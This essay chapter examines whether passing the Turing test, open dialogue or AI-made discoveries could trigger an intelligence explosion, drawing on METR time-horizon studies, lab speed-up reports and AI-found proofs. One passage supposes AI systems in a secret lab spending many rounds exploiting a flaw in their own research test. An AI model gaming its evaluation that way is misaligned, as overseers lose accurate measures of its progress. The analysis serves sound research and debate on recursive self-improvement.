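Machines met Turing's forecast about 25 years late. Even without the persona, judges of GPT-4.5 were correct 64% of the time across the two five-minute groups, within the 70% limit he forecast. *Who are you?* describes an earlier online game in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with a single partner. Those talking to a bot recognized it only 60% of the time.

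Later tests support the same conclusion, but less decisively. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, where the researchers expected the model to struggle with the language and culture. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With so few games, the result is also compatible with judges who would be right two-thirds of the time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people read online discussions among several users and identified the human discussion 61% of the time, so the imitation was good but detectable.

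The persona results are the best reason to doubt that passing could start an intelligence explosion. With an extra page or so of instructions to act like a shy teenager, GPT-4.5 went from losing to real people to beating them nearly three times out of four. The instructions did not change its ability to write code or reason about a circuit.

The judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of their more reliable clues was that a witness who did not know something was more likely to be a person. A machine with expert knowledge of everything therefore has to hide most of it to pass. Bergen says of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness" (Dolan, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, 2026).

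Passing the Turing test has had consequences, but not runaway ones. Jones and Bergen point to effects on jobs that consist of short conversations, to fraud, and to the chance that people will spend more time with simulated companions than with each other. By the definition of Szabo's reader, a pass in a psychology experiment may mean that the singularity has already happened. Altman thinks that it has begun, but without a tipping point, so on his view a test result would not be the trigger.

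### The silent designer and the fluent talker

Short tests may be too easy, and a fuller kind of conversation might matter more. It could be evidence that a machine has general ability, give the machine access to human knowledge, or let ideas build on one another. Two imaginary machines help to separate these possibilities. The first designs better chips than any engineer but cannot hold a conversation. It takes a file of requirements and returns a layout. The second talks fluently about anything, including chips, but has never had an idea that was both new and useful.

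The Turing test ranks the two machines in the wrong order for anybody watching for an intelligence explosion, because the talker passes and the designer fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* defends Turing against cases like the designer, since he claimed only that a machine that converses as people do is probably intelligent, not that every intelligent machine could do it. A brilliant machine that never lied, for example, would fail as soon as a judge asked whether it was a machine.

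Passing even a long Turing test need not show that a machine can design chips. Expert judges with two hours each, as in Kurzweil's bet, would expose many weaknesses that small talk misses. For instance, they could teach the machine something new and see whether it could use it. But the machine only has to match its human competitor, and most people cannot design chips. Both could decline a request for a new processor, as Turing's witness declined to write a sonnet. If the organizers chose a chip designer as the human competitor, the test would become an examination in chip design conducted by text.

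Conversation is a better channel for teaching than rewards and punishments alone. Turing thought those would be far too slow because each one conveys so little. He joked that a child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education is possible if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Szabo, by contrast, compared computers to a Keller who had also lost most of her sense of touch. He wrote that nearly all human data was meaningless to them and that programmers spent most of their time getting information in and out.

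Language models have removed much of that obstacle, since they learn directly from human writing and people can instruct them in ordinary words. The silent designer would be at a disadvantage because engineers would have to translate every requirement and relevant discovery into its file format, which would lengthen each round of improvement. But the rounds would continue, and the designer would learn much of what it needed from testing its chips, as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games. The talker has excellent access to human knowledge but adds nothing to it.

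The best argument for dialogue as a trigger comes from Turing's comparison of minds to atomic piles. Suppose each idea a researcher has prompts 0.6 further ideas in her own head, so that on her own she is subcritical. If she and a colleague tell each other all their ideas, and each idea also prompts 0.6 in his head, then every idea leads to 1.2 new ones. The pair is supercritical, although neither of them is alone. Similarly, in a small pile, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they can split another atom, much as an idea is lost if nobody mentions it. Connecting minds could therefore make a group supercritical without making any member cleverer.

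That argument depends on how many new ideas come back, which fluency does not indicate. The talker replies to every remark, but its k for useful new ideas is zero. Chip design is supercritical without any conversation if the designer learns from each chip more than one improvement for the next. Copies of one AI system might also gain little from talking to each other, like a company staffed entirely by Avas. When AI systems doing research do benefit from exchange, they can share code, test results and drafts in whatever form suits them, even one that a person would not recognize as conversation.

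Talking like a person is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an intelligence explosion. It looks like an H by the test of G and H, because better AI research produces systems that talk better, but talking better does not make a system better at building such systems. Conversational ability is useful mainly while people and AI systems share the work, because it saves time when one hands a task to the other.

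### Open exchange among people

"Dialogue" can also mean the exchange of ideas and criticism in a free society, and in that sense the machine's own ability to converse hardly matters. In a 1998 comment on Vinge's singularity, Brin argued that science, justice, democracy and free markets all depend on "the mutual accountability that comes from open flows of information". He admired the West's suspicion of authority but worried that people might take it so far that society broke apart. He wrote that a singularity "cannot happen if only centrifugal forces operate", and that it also needs virtues that bind people together as citizens who respect one another.

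Brin's comment is brief, and he asserts this more than he argues for it. But the mechanism is familiar from science, where a researcher publishes a result, rivals who want to prove it wrong check it, and others build on whatever survives. In Turing's terms, publication raises k, since an idea that reaches thousands of people is more likely to prompt another.

Suppose one AI company stops publishing. It starts with everything other researchers have made public, and its AI systems keep improving themselves by trial and error on the company's own chips, recording the results in a shared library. None of the growth equations would need a term for what outsiders know. A company of human researchers that cut itself off would lose most of the people who might build on its ideas, but a company with a hundred thousand AI researchers might be able to replace many of them.

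The history of the real pile supports both sides. Fermi's reactor started up in secret, as part of the Manhattan Project. But Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had published the chemical evidence for fission in an ordinary journal in early 1939, and physicists in several countries had discussed it freely for months. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the project's bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos, insisted on regular talks where scientists from different groups discussed the whole problem. The wartime work needed open exchange before the project and within it, but managed without open exchange with outsiders. An AI company could follow the same pattern.

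If the company worked in secret and its internal test of research ability had a flaw, its systems could spend many rounds getting better at exploiting the flaw, with no rival to point it out. Outside critics matter less for things that are easy to measure, such as chip speed. A secret loop could still run, but it would probably waste more effort than an open one and might stall where good tests were scarce.

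Brin's point about holding society together is harder to dismiss. Another contributor to the same set of comments argued that any group that raced ahead would still need supplies and would have to protect itself from "outraged humanity". An AI company needs power stations, chip factories in several countries, and courts that enforce its contracts. Until machines can supply all of these themselves, a working society is a precondition, but it does not have to be an open one. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 while censoring its press and restricting foreign travel, though its computer industry later turned to copying IBM's designs. Openness helps, but it is not sufficient, since scientists have been publishing and criticizing each other's work for more than three centuries without setting off an intelligence explosion.

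## Useful discovery as a condition

Some people expect the singularity to begin when machines can make discoveries in place of human scientists. To make this testable, we can define a useful discovery as something that nobody knew before and that works when people try it. A new drug suggested by a chatbot doesn't count until people try it and it works, and the treatments in a medical textbook don't count because they are already known.

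It also matters what a discovery is used for. A new antibiotic helps patients, and a new theorem helps mathematicians prove further theorems. Only a discovery about AI, such as a cheaper way to train models, can be used directly to improve the system that made it.

An antibiotic or a theorem can contribute to AI research indirectly. A company could sell the antibiotic and spend the profit on chips. A theorem may find a use decades later, as old results about prime numbers did when cryptographers took them up in the 1970s. But these contributions depend on clinical trials, chip factories and luck, so each round of improvement takes years, and the resulting machine may be no better at finding antibiotics or theorems.

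### Proofs that do nothing for the prover

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size brings points that were 5 apart to a distance of 1. Each of these points then has 12 such neighbours, four along its row and column and eight more because 3² + 4² = 5². Other well-chosen scaling factors give more, but the number grows extremely slowly with the size of the grid. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for large n the number of pairs stays below n raised to any fixed power above 1.

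In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, showing that some arrangements exceed a fixed power above 1. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about how much a quantum computer can gain over an ordinary one when answering a yes-or-no question by looking up bits of a long input. If the quantum computer makes T look-ups, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies a lot between inputs, at least one bit has a large influence on it. If they are right, an ordinary computer could imitate the quantum one on most inputs by repeatedly looking up the most influential remaining bit until the answer hardly varied.

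The startup Physical Superintelligence proved this in early November 2026. The Quantum Insider reported that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day. The proof was certified by Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Aaronson wrote on his blog that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it.

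In the same month, Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #196* that the proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, which a machine could check but nobody could have read, until Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

A proof can be hard to find but easy to check. Anthropic's model Fable helped find another 2026 result, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that anyone can verify it extremely quickly, but that a brute-force search would almost certainly have missed it.

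None of these results makes AI better at AI research. No step in training a model depends on how many points can lie one unit apart. If anything, the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem rules out a shortcut, an exponential reduction in look-ups for yes-or-no questions on most inputs. Finding the proofs did not make the models more capable. But the proofs show that these models can carry a long argument to a correct conclusion, and a company can have a model with that ability work on its own training code.

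### A saving of 1%

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, made discoveries about AI itself. Its users supply a program to improve and an evaluator, which is code that automatically scores any version of the program. Language models from Google's Gemini family read some of the best versions so far, with their scores, and propose changes. The evaluator runs each changed version, and a database keeps the good ones, along with some unusual ones, as starting points for later rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a similar method, but it works on its own scaffolding instead of a program its users choose.

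AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve's new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity of Google's data centres. It reported too that a better way of dividing up the large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training made that operation 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

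So Gemini models had shortened the training of Gemini models, which closed the loop, but the effect was very weak. If a 23% gain in one operation saves only 1% overall, that operation took up about a twentieth of the training time. Even if AlphaEvolve made it instantaneous, the total saving would be only about 5%. To save more, the system would have to find another part of the training to improve.

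Suppose that it could always find another 1% saving, that the first search took three months, and that each saving made the next search 1% faster. Efficiency would double after 70 rounds, which would take about 12.7 years, compared with 17.5 years if the searches didn't speed up. The software of AI models has been improving by a factor of about 2.5 a year, mostly through human research, so a 1% saving equals roughly four days of ordinary progress.

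The supply of such savings is also limited, because each idea can be found only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up. One was removing duplicated text from training data, and the other was correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

METR has directly tested whether AI agents can make discoveries of this kind. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, which uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps, or about 4% a step. METR estimated from interviews that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% speed gain, which comes to about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of those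 hours went into ideas that failed.

Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend on computing and running costs. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original. METR calculated that the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement was no more than $3,300 for any model. Above that budget, people would achieve more for the same money. The test covers one small model whose training code experts had already been improving for two years, and newer AI models have appeared since.

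The gains are much larger on code that nobody has optimised. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic regularly asks its newest model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The original code must have been very inefficient to allow such a large gain. The test shows that the models have quickly become much better at optimising code, but no company could speed up its real training runs by nearly as much, because its engineers have already removed most of the waste.

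### Tasks of 27 hours

The speedrun measures one sort of discovery. METR's time horizons measure how hard a task AI agents can complete in general, and they have become the most widely quoted evidence about how close AI is to doing AI research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of those who succeed is the length of the task.
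2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year.

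A horizon of 27 hours means that an agent is expected to succeed on about half of the tasks that take people 27 hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people, and their chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's professionals started each task without knowing the project, as a new employee would, so an expert who knew it would need less time.

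The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the people METR hired were systematically faster or slower than others, by as much as individuals usually differ, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62.

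The difficulty of extending task length by a given multiple also depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

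Even a perfect measurement of time horizons would not show that AI was speeding up its own development. Time horizons also grow because companies spend more on training, and one would expect a steady doubling time if people did all the research on a growing budget. The measure is better suited to estimating how much of the research AI could take over.

For that purpose, METR's measure probably overstates AI's ability, because much real research lacks the clear goals and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. By that measure, the 50% horizon was under four hours, compared with METR's 27. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and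 Google, that forecasts based on METR's curve have greatly overestimated what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

Naam is right about how well OpenAI's agents performed, but they were also improving quickly. In March, they had succeeded on 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. An agent that fails more than half the time can still save a researcher hours if it costs little to run and its failures are easy to spot.

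### What the laboratories report

Each of the leading laboratories has published figures on how far AI speeds up its research, but no two have measured the same thing.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, although its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

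Counting code changes gives a typo fix the same weight as a new training method, and "steer" could mean a week of supervision or a one-line instruction. The index's steady rise is more informative, but it doesn't show what would have happened without AI. If good ideas are getting harder to find, AI may have supplied the extra research that kept the index rising at the same rate.

This might help explain why Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different account a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in connection with faster Gemini releases. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to newer work than the October report covered. He gave no figure comparable with the index, so his remark is weaker evidence than the report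 it seems to contradict.

OpenAI's report measures how well agents perform and how much researchers value them. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models. In October, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62% more than in September. When asked what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, researchers gave median answers of 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

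Researchers would be unlikely to spend so much on something they didn't find useful, but their spending doesn't measure the benefit, and their willingness to spend reflects an opinion about one team's work. OpenAI's figures do not include an estimate of how much faster its models are improving as a result, and the company says that people are still central to the research.

Anthropic has published, or allowed others to publish, figures ranging from about 2 to 12. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the code each engineer produces, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The Decoder adds a staff survey result and Anthropic's view that the true figure was a bit lower. The rest come from METR's study of the company, summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

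| Measure at Anthropic | Speed-up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, spring 2026 | 8 times | Counts quantity, whatever the code is worth |
| 130 employees' estimates of their output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 times (median) | People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Informal polls on the office chat system, October 2026 | up to 12 times | Staff answered with little effort |
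| Growth of the benchmark index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times | Covers only tasks that are easy to score |

The larger numbers describe individuals, while the smallest describes the company's progress. A programmer who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments and agree on plans with colleagues. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the survey's figure would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as if all its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely.

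### Two years of progress in one

The last row of the table is the best public evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks its researchers spent inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed staff and saw internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

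METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration and was confident that it was not faster growth in computing power. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 if the pace was 1.9 times the old one. Researchers told METR that AI mostly helped people and seldom contributed entirely by itself.

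Outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but thought it was hard to say exactly how much.

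Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found that the report "is missing too much", and notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. In May, METR (2026) nevertheless judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR also gave reasons to doubt its own estimate. The index might exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

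If the doubling is real and AI caused it, that would be recursive self-improvement, but it need not lead to an intelligence explosion. A single doubling is consistent with both a steady pace and an accelerating one. If the pace stays at twice the old one, ten years' worth of progress takes five years. If it instead doubles again with every further two years' worth of progress, each round takes half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's example, and infinitely many rounds fit within two years.

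Later estimates of the speed-up have been higher. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more, and that the figure for Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher partly because it includes unreleased models, so the three numbers do not show how the pace changed over those weeks.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) draws the more alarming conclusion that Anthropic seems already to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company defines this as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automated research as the plausible cause. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She is a METR researcher but did not work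 on the study or see the unredacted version.

The argument depends on that condition. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and has little confidence in its final view. The published evidence therefore makes compounding a serious possibility but does not show that it has begun.

### The claim that nobody has seen it happen

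A year earlier, a sceptic could say there was nothing to extrapolate. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi counted "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described. El Louadi argued that every experiment designed to produce sustained self-improvement had brought modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off. El Louadi added that people had conceived all the important new model designs of the previous three years, and that progress had followed smooth curves as computing power grew, with no sudden upturn.

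El Louadi's claim covered only self-improvement that was sustained, open-ended and autonomous. AlphaEvolve had already helped to speed up the training of the models behind it, but El Louadi could discount this because people chose the goals and wrote the scoring code. As far as the public evidence goes, the claim still holds. METR found that AI was mainly assisting people at Anthropic, and a year of faster progress is not long enough to establish that the faster pace will last.

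But the argument depends on AI playing no part in its own progress, and the claim no longer shows that. The index of Anthropic's models turned upwards around October 2025, a month before the paper's date, though outsiders could not have seen it then. An intelligence explosion also does not have to be autonomous at the start, since people and machines can form the loop together.

El Louadi's most concrete evidence was that spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But those gains had to shrink as models approached 100%. A model that goes from 88% to 91.6% gains only 3.6 points but eliminates 30% of its remaining errors. The rise in spending is better evidence because it suggests that improvements were becoming more expensive, but Tadepalli's model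 already allows for that.

### Where nobody can check quickly

A computer can score most of the successes so far, as it can the mathematical proofs. Epoch AI looked for signs that AI progress had sped up and found them in three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have made a deliberate effort and software can check the answers. Easy checking lets a system sort its good ideas from its bad ones and lets developers train the system by rewarding correct answers.

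Choosing what to research is different because a laboratory may wait months to learn whether a new direction was a good choice, and even then it will not know what the alternatives would have produced. METR's latest tests include work that calls for this kind of judgement. In one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models of a year before. Trends are hard to establish here, and the work is hard to automate, because somebody has to read and judge each answer.

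Even a discovery with a numerical score can be slow to confirm if the gain is small. In the NanoGPT speedrun test, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed at first to have made progress, but the gains turned out to be random noise. Suppose that training times vary by 2% from run to run by chance. To detect a 1% improvement reliably, a researcher would need about 60 runs each of the old and new versions. With two-minute runs, that takes about four hours on one machine. A company can't repeat a three-month training run that occupies most of its chips 120 times, so it has to rely on smaller tests and hope that their results carry over.

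Slow checking has never stopped human research. People have always chosen directions on thin evidence, and in a team of people and AI they can keep doing so while AI handles the parts it can test. This limits the loop to the speed of its slowest decisions, but those decisions may be few. If a laboratory makes one major choice of direction a year and AI makes the work that follows ten times as fast, the laboratory will soon have to make ten such choices a year. People will then either choose more hastily or hand some of the choices to AI.

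### The discovery that would set off the rest

Whether a discovery could trigger an intelligence explosion depends more on how much it helps find later discoveries than on how brilliant it is. Suppose each gain in AI research produces enough extra research to find another gain nine-tenths as large. A first improvement of 1% is followed by improvements of 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, and the whole series adds up to about 10%. Now suppose someone finds a way to learn more from small experiments, so that each gain leads to another that is a tenth larger. Starting again from 1%, the tenth improvement is 2.4% and the fiftieth is over 100%.

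The new experimental method might look minor next to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it would still be the trigger because it was the last missing condition. It would not be a trigger in a laboratory where each gain led to another only half as large, because raising that fraction to six-tenths would still leave each gain smaller than the last. Either a person or a machine could make the discovery. A machine's ability to discover would matter afterwards, when improvements have to keep coming quickly.

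In Chalmers's terms, skill at geometry is an H, something that better AI research would improve, while skill at finding better ways to do AI research is a candidate for G. Discoveries in other fields are still some evidence of skill at AI research, because the same general-purpose models now do both. A model that can prove a theorem after three days of searching can probably also find a fault in a training program. It is less likely to be good at choosing which program to write, because that choice doesn't come with a definition of success, as a theorem's statement does.
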